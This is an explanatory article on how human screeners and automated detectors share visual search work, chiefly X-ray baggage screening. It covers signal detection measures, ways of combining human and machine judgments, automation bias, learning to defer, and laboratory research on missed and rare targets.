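# People and automated detectors in visual search and inspection: support or replacement?

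## The search task, the machines, and the ways to share the work

At an airport checkpoint, a security officer called a screener looks at an X-ray image of each passenger's bag and decides whether the bag is harmless or whether a colleague should open it. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, report that this decision takes seconds. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave participants in their laboratory version either five or ten seconds. In the image, metal appears blue, organic material orange, materials of medium density green, and the densest objects black. Nearly everything appears partly transparent, so a knife takes on some of the colour of whatever lies above and below it. According to *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity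 with ‘targetless’ search training*, this overlap also blurs the boundaries between objects.

Software can now search the same picture in about a tenth of a second. It could replace screeners, help them while they still make the decisions, or take over part of the work. Radiologists, railway track inspectors, camera operators and teams looking for missing people face similar choices. Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* that people still do most of the baggage inspection.

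### What these tasks have in common

Searchers examine many cases, and very few contain a target, the thing they are looking for. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. The standard laboratory search task includes a target in half the trials, so much of what psychologists know about search comes from conditions that no radiologist works in. The share of cases that contain a target is called the prevalence, and it matters because people find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

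The targets are also faint and surrounded by things that resemble them, such as a tumour in tissue of similar brightness or a crack among scratches. Misses and false alarms also differ greatly in the harm they do. In baggage screening, a false alarm leads to a few minutes of needless searching, while a missed bomb can destroy an aircraft. The difference is smaller in breast screening, where a false alarm means a recall, more tests and some frightening days.

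Searchers in these tasks also seldom learn what they missed. Wolfe notes that a patient whose cancer the radiologist overlooked may leave the clinic and never return. Airport machines partly remedy this by inserting stored pictures of weapons into the images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes this practice as a source of both extra targets and feedback that would otherwise be missing. But to count the real targets that were missed, someone has to look for them.

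### Four outcomes and what to compute from them

A yes-or-no decision about a case can end in four ways. Reporting a target is a hit if the case contains one and a false alarm if it doesn't. Passing the case is a miss if it contains a target and a correct rejection if it doesn't. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of cases with a target. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of cases without one.

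In *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a detector (software that marks or scores possible targets) on 33,819 X-ray images from airport checkpoints, which more than 100 screeners had already judged. An expert then checked the screeners' and the detector's results and found that 8,627 bags held something forbidden, a prevalence of 26%.

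| | Screeners | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 7,787 | 8,288 |
| Misses | 840 | 339 |
| False alarms | 1,224 | 4,952 |
| Correct rejections | 23,968 | 20,240 |
| Hit rate | 90.3% | 96.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 4.9% | 19.7% |

So which is better? The detector finds more, but it also stops four times as many harmless bags, and anyone can raise a hit rate by saying yes more often. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, separates the two things. It supposes that each case produces some amount of evidence for a target. Over many cases the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, a lower one for target-free cases and a higher one for target cases. The searcher reports a target whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, the criterion. A strict criterion lowers both rates and a lax one raises both. How far apart the curves lie is a separate matter, and d′ (discriminability)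 measures that distance in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the screeners, z(0.903) is 1.30 and z(0.049) is −1.66, which gives a d′ of 2.96, compared with 2.61 for the detector. A common measure of the criterion is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], where zero is neutral and positive values are cautious. The screeners' c is 0.18 and the detector's is −0.45. By these measures, the detector's higher hit rate comes from a less cautious criterion, and the screeners are better at telling bags that contain a target from bags that don't.

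That conclusion is shakier than it looks. The formula assumes that both bell curves have the same spread. When Sterchi and colleagues told 31 professional screeners to report targets more readily, their d′ fell, which shouldn't happen if d′ measures ability alone. A likely reason is that forbidden items vary in how hard they are to see, which widens the target curve. An alternative measure allows for this through *s*, the spread of the target-free curve divided by that of the target curve:

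d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s · z(false-alarm rate)]

They estimated s at 0.5 from a further experiment with 124 screeners and recommended reporting d<sub>a</sub> with that value beside d′. On Huang and colleagues' counts, this d<sub>a</sub> is slightly higher for the detector, 2.76 to 2.69, though the 0.5 comes from people and the detector's value may differ. The ranking of person and machine reverses with the assumed shape of a curve, which is a good reason to distrust any verdict based on a single pair of rates.

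About 82% of the items that screeners stopped were power banks, so the task differs from a search for rare bombs. The count omits any forbidden items that both the screeners and the detector missed, so if there were any, both hit rates are too high. Huang and colleagues, who work for a Chinese police research institute and a related company, also use "false alarm rate" in a different sense, to mean the share of *stopped bags* that were harmless. This share was 13.6% for the screeners and 37.4% for the detector.

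The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on prevalence. If one bag in 1,000 held a target and the screeners' two rates stayed the same, only about one in 55 of their alarms would be real. For the detector, it would be about one in 200.

### How a detector turns an image into alarms

A learned detector is a large set of numerical filters whose settings come from examples. People draw boxes round guns, knives and bottles in thousands of images and label each box. A training program repeatedly runs the images through the filters, compares the resulting boxes with the ones people drew, and adjusts the settings to reduce the difference. After training, the detector takes in a new image as a grid of numbers and produces a list of objects. Each entry gives the kind of object, a rectangle marking its location, and a score, usually between 0 and 1.

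Cani and colleagues compared ten detector designs on six public collections of X-ray images. Some detectors, such as the R-CNN family, pick out candidate regions and then classify each one. The YOLO family ("you only look once") does both in a single pass, which saves time.

Somebody has to choose a threshold for the scores, and the software raises an alarm for every mark that scores above it. Suppose a bag yields a bottle at 0.85 and a knife at 0.40. With the threshold at 0.5, the software flags only the bottle. At 0.3, it also flags the knife, as well as a number of umbrellas and belt buckles in other people's bags. The threshold does for the detector what the criterion does for a person, except that an engineer or a regulator can set it exactly and it stays fixed until someone changes it. A score of 0.40 does not necessarily mean a 40% chance of a knife. Scores rank the marks, and turning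 them into probabilities takes a separate calibration that holds only for cases like the ones used to make it.

A detector's hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. The ROC curve, which plots hit rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies, is more informative than a single pair of rates.

Detectors share some of the screener's difficulties, namely poor contrast and overlapping objects. Other difficulties come from how detectors learn. Scanner models differ, and a detector trained on one may do worse on another. Training images of forbidden items are scarce. SIXray, the largest public collection that Cani and colleagues list, has over a million images, but only 0.85% of them contain a forbidden item. New threats also appear that are not in any training image. In Huang and colleagues' data, all 13,240 of the detector's alarms were for five common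 kinds of item, such as power banks and lighters. The screeners had also stopped 144 bags for rarer items, including knives, tools and mercury.

### Six ways to share the work

There are six basic ways to arrange a person and a detector. They differ most in the last column, which lists the errors that nobody has the chance to correct.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | Who decides | Errors that can no longer be caught |
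|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The person sees every case; there is no detector | The person | Every target the person misses |
| Advice | The person sees every case together with the detector's marks | The person | Targets that neither notices, and correct marks that the person dismisses |
| Independent second reading | Person and detector each go through every case, and the person does not see the marks | A fixed rule, such as "report if either reports" | Under "either", targets that both miss; under "both must agree", targets that either one misses |
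| Clearing filter | The detector processes every case; people see only those it does not clear | The detector for cleared cases, the person for the rest | Targets in cleared cases |
| Alarm verification | The detector processes everything; the person sees only its alarms | The person, but only about alarms | Targets that raise no alarm, and real alarms that the person dismisses |
| Machine alone | Only the detector processes the cases | The threshold | Every miss and every false alarm of the detector |

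The table gives less space to false alarms than to misses because most systems have a later step that catches false alarms, such as a bag search or a biopsy, but usually have none that catches misses.

A detector's advice can appear on the screen in several forms. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, tested a red frame round the suspected item and one round the whole bag, which warns the screener without showing where to look. A frame round the item saves the screener from searching for it, but may draw attention away from a second, unframed weapon.

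The clearing filter and alarm verification are similar in that nobody looks at what the detector lets through. A clearing filter removes the cases that look safest and leaves the rest for a person to search properly. Alarm verification instead sends a person particular alarms to confirm or reject, as when a camera system reports an intruder and a guard looks at the clip.

European aviation law now allows software to clear cabin bags. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires a screener to view every image from an ordinary X-ray machine. If the scanner detects explosives automatically, approved software may analyse the image instead, and the screener must resolve each of the software's alarms. Products followed slowly, and the public list that the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) updated on 28 July 2026 has two entries for such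 software, dated January and April 2026. *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) reported that the April approval covers "alarm-only" screening, in which operators do not routinely view each image.

People describe all four of the middle arrangements as having "a human in the loop", so the phrase alone doesn't tell a reader which system is at a checkpoint. Huang and colleagues use it for two schemes on the same bags. In one, the detector's alarms are final and screeners check only the bags it cleared, which gives the same result as a second reading under the "either" rule. The hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is 22.6%. In the other, a clearing filter, the detector's clearances are final and screeners check only the bags it stopped. The false-alarm rate falls to 1.9%, but the hit rate drops to 86.3%, below that of the screeners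 alone. (Huang and colleagues print 96.1%, a figure that counts as caught 840 bags the screeners had cleared.) Both sets of results come from recombining recorded decisions; nobody worked under either scheme.

### Automation bias

People often judge a case differently when a machine has already given an answer, but the arithmetic above assumes they don't. Automation bias means giving a machine's output too much weight, and Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, distinguishes two forms. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a screener passes a bag with a gun in it because no red frame appeared. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction or warning without checking it against other information, or despite that information, as when a screener sends a harmless bag for search because a red frame appeared.

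Skitka's experiment shows that people with an automated aid can miss events it doesn't announce and follow recommendations that other information contradicts. Eighty students did a simulated flying task in which they tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and responded to points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six further occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Almost a quarter followed it all six times.

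The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. The task was not visual search and the students were not pilots, but checking the aid took only a glance at a gauge, whereas checking a cluttered X-ray image takes more than a glance.

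The aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 without it. It improved their responses to the many events it got right but worsened their responses to the few it got wrong. Whether the aid is worth using therefore depends on which events matter, and it may not be if those few are bombs.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* makes a different distinction, between weak automation bias, where people never check the contrary evidence available to them, and strong automation bias, where they know of it and follow the machine anyway. The two presumably need different remedies. Adding explanations to the machine's output is a popular remedy, but a review by Conti (2026), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, found that explanations often fail to reduce the bias, and that getting people to put more effort into checking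 works better.

### Replace, support or divide

The case for replacement is that a person who can overrule a better machine will sometimes overrule it when it is right. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people advised by a simulated face-recognition system did worse, on average, than the system did alone. They missed its rare errors and overturned some of its correct answers, so the team gain (the performance of the pair minus that of the better of the two alone) was negative. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) found that explosives in cabin bags were detected better when the machine's decision stood than when screeners could dismiss its alarms on screen, though with slightly more false alarms. They recommended considering automated decisions. The weak point of replacement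 is that a detector trained to find five kinds of item cannot replace someone who also recognises items outside its training, such as a jar of mercury.

Rieger and colleagues observe that decision aids usually leave the final decision to a person. This has advantages, because people can recognise an object that no training set contained and can answer for a decision. But the person must have real authority to decide. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a human does not by itself improve outcomes, and rejects the assumption that a human and a machine together are inherently better than either alone. It uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which a person formally decides but in effect follows the machine. An operator may lack the time or knowledge to disagree, or may fear the consequences of overruling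 a machine that later proves right.

Another proposal is to divide the cases between machines and people. In 2022 CASRA's *News & Newsletter*, from a Swiss centre for research on security screening, suggested that machines might one day clear at least a share of cabin bags with no human inspection, which European rules now permit. This would save labour. Under Huang and colleagues' clearing filter, screeners would look at 13,240 images instead of 33,819, and 63% of the bags they saw would contain forbidden items, instead of 26%. The calculated hit rate of 86.3% may be too low, since people find a larger share of targets when targets are more common, or too high, if screeners come to assume that the machine has already done the hard part.

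Much of the disagreement is about error overlap, the degree to which the person and the detector fail on the same cases. A second look by either one is worth a lot if they miss different targets, but mostly adds work if they miss the same ones. When their misses differ, replacing the person loses the targets that only the person would have caught. Huang and colleagues' data cannot show how much the errors overlap, even for their own airport bags, because forbidden items that both missed were never counted.

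## What signal detection theory predicts for a person and a detector combined

Signal detection theory predicts the most that a person and a detector can gain by judging the same bag together. It also predicts how much of that gain remains when the detector gives only a yes or no, when a fixed rule combines the two judgments, or when the person uses the detector's advice badly.

### The ceiling

Suppose a screener and a detector each turn a bag into a single number, their evidence for a target. For harmless bags, each judge's numbers scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For bags with a target, they scatter just as widely around that judge's d′. To combine the judges, multiply each number by a weight and add the results. If the errors are independent, the best weights are the d′ values themselves. The gap between the two kinds of bag is then d′₁² + d′₂², and the spread of the sum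 is √(d′₁² + d′₂²). Dividing the gap by the spread gives the d′ of the pair:

d′(team) = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

The combined d′ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two separate d′ values. A screener with a d′ of 2.5 and a detector with a d′ of 1.5 reach 2.92 together. If the detector's d′ were only 0.5, they would reach 2.55, only 0.05 more than the screener alone.

Independence is a generous assumption. A hair dryer shaped like a pistol is likely to fool both judges. Let ρ be the correlation between their evidence across bags of the same kind, so that 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The ceiling becomes

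d′(team)² = (d′₁² + d′₂² − 2ρd′₁d′₂) / (1 − ρ²)

For the same screener and detector, with the criterion set so that 5% of harmless bags raise an alarm:

| Who decides | Best d′ | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1.50 | 44% |
| Screener alone | 2.50 | 80% |
| Both, ρ = 0.6 | 2.50 | 80% |
| Both, ρ = 0.3 | 2.62 | 84% |
| Both, ρ = 0 | 2.92 | 90% |

At a correlation (ρ) of 0.6, the detector adds nothing to the screener's evidence, although on its own it is far better than guessing. Each extra point from the screener predicts 0.6 of a point from the detector. Target bags score 2.5 points higher with the screener, so they should score 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 points higher with the detector. This equals the detector's d′, so the detector's evidence is just what the screener's evidence already predicted, plus some noise. In general, combining the two gives no gain when ρ equals the weaker d′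 divided by the stronger.

Beyond that point the formula gives a gain again, 2.64 at ρ = 0.8, but only because the best weight for the detector turns negative. The detector's score then helps to estimate the noise it shares with the person, so that this noise can be subtracted. In practice, a screener would have to treat a higher detector score as a slight reason to let the bag through, which a checkpoint is unlikely to adopt as a rule.

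Two equally good judges are better placed, because the ratio of their d′ values is 1 and combining them gives some gain at any correlation below 1. If each has a d′ of 2 and ρ is 0.6, their combined d′ is 2.24. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive a stricter limit on correlation, above which no rule based on the judges' answers and confidence can beat the better judge. For equally accurate judges this limit is well below 1, which seems to conflict with the formula above. Their limit applies to the correlation between the judges' errors rather than their evidence, and their simple expression for it holds only for judges close to chance, so it is of little use for a screener who is right nine times in ten.

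The ceiling also supposes that the detector passes on its full score. A red frame carries less information, because a bag that scored just above the threshold looks the same as one that scored far above it. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, computed the best a person can do with a machine that says only yes or no, and fitted an approximation for independent errors:

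d′(team) ≈ √(d′<sub>person</sub>² + d′<sub>machine</sub>² − 0.3 · d′<sub>person</sub> · d′<sub>machine</sub>)

For d′ values of 2.5 and 1.5, this gives 2.72, so reducing the score to a verdict loses about half of the possible gain. Meyer and Kuchar's calculations also show that combining a person and a machine of unequal sensitivity adds little. A person with a d′ of 1 raises a machine's d′ of 2 to only about 2.06, even when the person uses the machine perfectly.

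### Either or both

Fixed rules for combining the two judgments are simpler. Suppose a person finds 80% of targets and a detector finds 90%, with independent errors. In alarm verification, both must report a target, so together they find 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of targets, fewer than either finds alone. In an independent second reading with the "either" rule, a report from either is enough, so together they miss 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of targets and find 98%.

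Verification reduces false alarms, while the "either" rule increases them. If the person wrongly stops 5% of harmless bags and the detector 10%, verification stops 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of them and the "either" rule stops 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 80% | 5% | 2.49 |
| Detector | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |
| Alarm verification | 72% | 0.5% | 3.16 |
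| Report if either reports | 98% | 14.5% | 3.11 |

The two rules have nearly equal d′, and both beat the person or the detector alone, though they fall short of the ceiling of 3.57. They differ mainly in criterion, so part of the "either" rule's 98% comes from saying yes more often. The detector could do that by itself. If its threshold were lowered until it stopped 14.5% of harmless bags, it would find 93% of targets, so the person adds the other five percentage points. By the same comparison, verification is better than it looks, because a detector strict enough to stop only 0.5% of harmless bags would find about half of the targets.

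The choice between the rules depends on the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm, and for bombs the "either" rule is the obvious candidate. An airport that prefers verification, perhaps because it has too few staff to inspect every bag, can lower the detector's threshold to compensate. If the detector stopped 30% of harmless bags, it would catch 98% of targets, and the system would find 78%. But the person would have three times as many alarms to check, and no detector setting could raise the total above the 80% that the person would find alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled alarm verification with partly correlated judges and found that performance was highly sensitive to how the machine's threshold interacts with the person's monitoring strategy, so engineers need to consider both when they tune the detector.

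These results depend on how much the person's and the detector's errors overlap. In an example with 100 targets, the person finds 80 and the detector finds 90. If the person also misses all ten targets that the detector misses, the "either" rule yields 90 targets and verification, which requires both to find a target, yields 80. If they have no misses in common, the "either" rule yields 100 and verification yields 70. Each shared miss lowers the "either" total by one and raises the verification total by one, so the overlap between real screeners' and detectors' errors is worth measuring before choosing a rule.

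### When targets are rare

A detector with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2% has a d′ of 3.70, better than the screeners or the detector in Huang and colleagues' airport data. If it checks 100,000 bags, ten of which contain a target, it raises on average 9.5 true alarms and about 2,000 false ones. Only about one alarm in 210 is real, so a guard who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 99% of the time.

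For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only one false alarm in about 10,500 harmless bags. Doing that while keeping the 95% hit rate would take a d′ of about 5.4. Having a person check the alarms would remove many false ones without requiring a more sensitive detector. Someone who confirms 80% of real alarms and 5% of false ones would pass on 7.6 targets and 100 false alarms, or one target in 14 reports. Together, the person and detector would miss 2.4 of the ten targets.

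A clearing filter also reduces the imbalance between bags with and without targets, by removing bags that people would otherwise search. If it clears 60% of 100,000 bags without losing any of the ten targets, people see 40,000 bags, and prevalence rises from one in 10,000 to one in 4,000. Clearing a share *f* of the bags without losing a target multiplies prevalence by 1/(1 − *f*), so the increase is modest until *f* is close to 1. To raise prevalence to one in 100, the filter would have to clear 99% of the bags.

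If the filter wrongly clears one of the ten targets, the screener can find at most nine. A screener with a hit rate of 80% would then catch 7.2 targets on average, instead of 8 without the filter. To match 8, the screener's hit rate on the remaining bags would have to rise to 89%. The higher prevalence and the extra time for each bag might raise it that far, but the filter removes the easy bags, so the remaining ones are harder than the usual mix.

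With a d′ of 3.70, a threshold low enough to hold back only 40% of harmless bags would, in theory, let through about one target in 3,500. But this estimate comes from the far tail of the bell curve, where the theory is least trustworthy. The detector's target curve also doesn't describe kinds of weapons that were absent from the training images. The detector may score such a weapon like a harmless bag, and no formula based on d′ can predict that.

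### What a person might do with advice

When a detector advises a person, the result depends on how the person uses the advice. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) set out several models of this in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*. The table applies them to a person with a d′ of 2 and a detector with a d′ of 3, both with neutral criteria and with independent errors. Alone, the detector is right 93% of the time and the person 84%.

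| What the person does | Team d′ |
|---|---|
| Weighs both judges' evidence by their d′ | 3.61 |
| Gives both judges' evidence equal weight | 3.54 |
| Shifts the criterion ideally after each verdict | 3.27 |
| Reports a target if either judge does | 3.09 |
| Always follows the better judge | 3.00 |
| Follows the detector on a random 93% of cases | 2.91 |
| Settles disagreements by tossing a coin | 2.42 |
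| Ignores the detector | 2.00 |

Equal weighting amounts to following the more confident judge, if confidence means distance from the neutral point. When two judges disagree, the sum of their numbers has the sign of the one larger in magnitude. Equal weighting gives a d′ of (d′₁ + d′₂)/√2, which is close to the ceiling for similar judges. The combined d′ falls below the better judge's own when the weaker judge's d′ is less than about 41% of the better judge's, because the weaker judge's confidence then counts for too much. If both judges expressed their confidence as accurate probabilities, following the more confident one would reach the ceiling.

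For the third row, the machine has to give only a yes or a no. An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds of a target by 0.933/0.067, or about 14, and silence divides them by 14. The person should therefore demand 14 times less evidence than usual after an alarm and 14 times more after silence. Meyer and Kuchar point out that the gap between these two criteria depends only on the machine's hit rate and false-alarm rate. The costs of errors and the prevalence of targets move both criteria together, so they don't change the gap.

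Ideal use of a good detector looks like automation bias. Working alone, this person would find 84% of the targets that the detector misses and confirm 16% of its false alarms. With the ideal criterion, the person finds only 38% of those targets and confirms 62% of the false alarms. An experimenter who counted these omission and commission errors might conclude that the person trusted the machine far too much, yet the pair is right 95% of the time, more often than either alone. Counting the machine's errors that people let through is therefore not enough to show that they rely on it too heavily. A study also has to compare their shift in criterion with the ideal shift.

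Meyer and Kuchar also worked out that too small a shift brings performance down towards the person's own level, and too large a shift moves it towards the machine's. When the two are about equally good, neither mistake lowers performance much. When they differ a lot, the combination beats the better one only within a narrow range of trust. In the experiments Meyer and Kuchar review, people mostly shifted the right way but too little. Bartlett and McCarley's volunteers came closest to the two random models in the table.

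Another way to look at advice is to treat the advice itself as the thing to detect. In the model of Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, a "hit" means taking correct advice that contradicts one's own first judgement, and a "false alarm" means taking incorrect advice that does. Suppose the person is right on 80% of cases and the machine on 90%, independently. They disagree on 26% of cases. The machine is right in 18% and the person in 8%, so

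share correct = 0.80 + 0.18 × (share of correct advice taken) − 0.08 × (share of incorrect advice taken)

If the person can't tell good advice from bad, the two shares are equal, and accuracy rises linearly from 80% for someone who never yields to 90% for someone who always does. Yielding only some of the time is therefore less accurate than always yielding. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) used a similar analysis and also concluded that considering advice is counterproductive for people who can't identify when the machine or they themselves are likely to be wrong.

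A person who can tell correct advice from wrong advice must also take enough of the correct advice to match the machine alone. With these numbers, a person who takes less than 56% of the correct contrary advice does worse than the machine, even if they reject all the wrong advice. Across the ten data sets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people took 34% of the correct contrary advice.

Their alternative is to hide the machine's answer. One person and the machine judge separately, and if they disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen the machine's answer breaks the tie. With the accuracies above and independent errors, this gives 92.8% correct, which is better than the machine alone, but 26% of cases need a second person. The model gives all errors equal weight. If one bag in 10,000 holds a target, someone who never reports anything is correct 99.99% of the time, so applying the scheme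 to a checkpoint requires calculating hits and false alarms separately. When the machine misses a target, both people have to find it for the scheme to report it, so the tie-break is a poor safeguard against the kinds of target the machine tends to miss.

### Learning to defer

A system can let either the person or the detector decide each case, instead of combining their answers. In learning to defer, engineers train a classifier together with a rejector, which selects whether the classifier or a person decides. Under the ideal rule in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), the system hands a case to the person when the person is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about it.

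An older method hands over the cases in which the detector's confidence is lowest, regardless of how accurate the person is on them. A detector might have only 70% confidence about a bag full of tangled cables, but it should keep the case if screeners are right about such bags only 60% of the time. If its confidence about a jar is 95% and screeners judge such jars correctly 99% of the time, it should hand the jar over. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras and colleagues, 2017) compared this method with a system that learned to defer, and found that the latter was more accurate for any given share of cases handed over.

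The rule minimises the number of errors and counts a miss the same as a false alarm. That is the wrong goal for rare targets, since a classifier can assign nearly any bag a probability near 1 of being harmless. The designers would have to give misses more weight than false alarms in training. They would also need a record of people's answers on many cases with known contents, including enough real targets to learn which ones people miss.

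A deeper limitation of deferral is that only one judge decides each case. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with an artificial task in which each case has two features and belongs to one of four classes. The machine gets one feature and the person gets the other. If each feature narrows the four classes to two, the two judges together could name the class every time, but under deferral whoever gets the case has to guess between two. Similarly, an X-ray screener may know that a bag was heavy, while the detector has measured the density of its contents.

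Most such systems also assume that the person is equally good all day. Mou and colleagues built a rejector that tracks the person's recent performance and hands over fewer cases as it drops. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.792 with standard deferral and 0.836 with the new rejector. The researchers had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to what a real hospital would see. The system can learn how the person is doing only from cases it hands over and for which somebody later establishes the truth, which rarely happens in baggage screening.

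### What the theory takes for granted

Fatigue is a problem for all the formulas because they treat d′ as fixed for each judge. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which the false-alarm rate was 17% in the early morning and 28% in the late morning. That might reflect a laxer criterion rather than a lower d′, but either change would leave a combination tuned for the early morning poorly tuned for the late morning.

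Setting the ideal weights and criteria also requires everyone to know how good the detector is. Moderate mistakes about this do little damage, but large ones can make the pair worse than the person alone. Suppose a screener with a d′ of 2.5 weights the detector as if its d′ were 3, when a new scanner has cut it to 1. Their combined d′ is 2.37, slightly below the screener's own, and neither the screener nor the airport is likely to notice the drop.

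Meyer and Kuchar list a further assumption, that the detector's output does not change the person's own evidence. In practice, people may look harder after an alarm, or less hard when they expect the detector to catch whatever they miss. If a screener's d′ falls from 2.5 to 2.0 because a detector with a d′ of 1.5 is also in use, their combined d′ can be at most √(2.0² + 1.5²) = 2.5. Even with independent errors and perfect weighting, the pair would do no better than the screener did alone.

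## Experiments on why people miss targets

Psychologists who study visual search investigate what determines a person's d′ and criterion, which signal detection theory takes as given. They track people's eye movements over an image, or vary how often targets appear and how long the task lasts, and count the misses. Their participants are mostly students and their targets are often letters, so some results apply to checkpoints and clinics better than others.

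### How a search proceeds

Nobody can take in a whole X-ray image at once. Vision is sharp only at the centre of gaze, over an area about as wide as a thumb held at arm's length. According to the entry on visual search in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the eyes move three or four times a second, which gives a screener with five seconds 15 to 20 looks at a bag. Attention can also shift without eye movements, and does so faster than the eyes move, but it still covers only part of the image at a time.

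The features of objects and the searcher's knowledge of the scene guide these looks. People register a few features, such as colour and orientation, across the whole image before they attend to any particular object. Someone looking for a green arrow can therefore go straight to the green items, and a single red item among green ones draws attention even when nobody is looking for it. In familiar scenes, people also look where the target is likely to be, such as on the pavement for pedestrians. This guidance helps little when the target shares its features with everything around it. To find a T among Ls, people have to check the letters more or less one by one, so each added letter makes the search longer.

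X-ray images weaken these guides. The colours of overlapping objects mix, so a screener can't find a knife by colour alone. A suitcase also lacks the predictable layout of a street scene, and a weapon may lie anywhere in it at any angle. Aerial photographs show familiar objects from above, small and often blurred, and volunteers searching satellite pictures tend to miss the smallest and least clear ones.

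When there is no target to find, the searcher has to decide when to stop, and most people stop before looking at everything. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 students who searched displays of 24 letters for a T or an O. When there was no target, the students looked directly at an average of 16 or 17 letters before correctly answering "absent". They may have seen some of the others in their peripheral vision.

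### Never looked at, or looked at and passed over

A searcher can miss a target by never looking at it, by looking at it without recognising it, or by recognising it as a possible target and deciding against it. Becker and colleagues used an eye tracker, which could distinguish the first kind of miss from the other two. In the ordinary version of the task, students missed 32% of all targets. They never looked at 17.8% of all targets, and they looked at about 14% but failed to report them.

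The balance seems to be different in radiology. *Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024) cites a review's estimate that perhaps 70% of missed breast lesions are visible enough to attract radiologists' attention. Making radiologists look at more of the image would do little to prevent those misses.

Telling an unrecognised target from a rejected one is harder. Researchers in radiology usually go by how long the eyes rest on the target. They take a glance to mean that the reader didn't recognise it, and a long or repeated look to mean that the reader considered and rejected it. The cut-off between a glance and a longer look is a convention, and gaze is only indirect evidence of what the reader thought. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) distinguish six kinds of failure in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, and argue that telling them apart requires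 different experiments.

Li and colleagues tested whether people miss the same target again by showing each display twice among hundreds of others. If someone misses 20% of targets purely at random, they should miss the same target both times in 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of cases. If the misses depend entirely on the display, they should miss it both times in 20% of cases. With white letters on plain grey, the misses were almost entirely random, and missing a T once did not predict missing it again.

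Li and colleagues then put letters in various shades of grey on a blotchy background that roughly imitated the texture of a mammogram. People missed more targets, and they now missed some of them repeatedly, mainly those close to the background in brightness. A second look by the same person should therefore recover many of the missed clear targets but fewer of the faint ones. The experiment doesn't establish whether two different people miss the same faint targets, which matters for hospitals that use two readers.

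### Rare targets

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task in which the targets were tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images held one, and 30% when only 1% did. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, list later studies that found the same effect in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and cancers in mammograms, some of which tested medical professionals.

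The effect of prevalence may continue well below 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of the items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had the least practice with the rarest items, so prevalence may not account for the whole gap.

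Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that two thresholds change when targets are rare. People use a stricter criterion for calling an inspected item a target, and they lower their quitting threshold, which governs how long they search before answering "absent". In the experiment, the criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" varied with prevalence, but sensitivity (d′) and the time people took to find a target did not.

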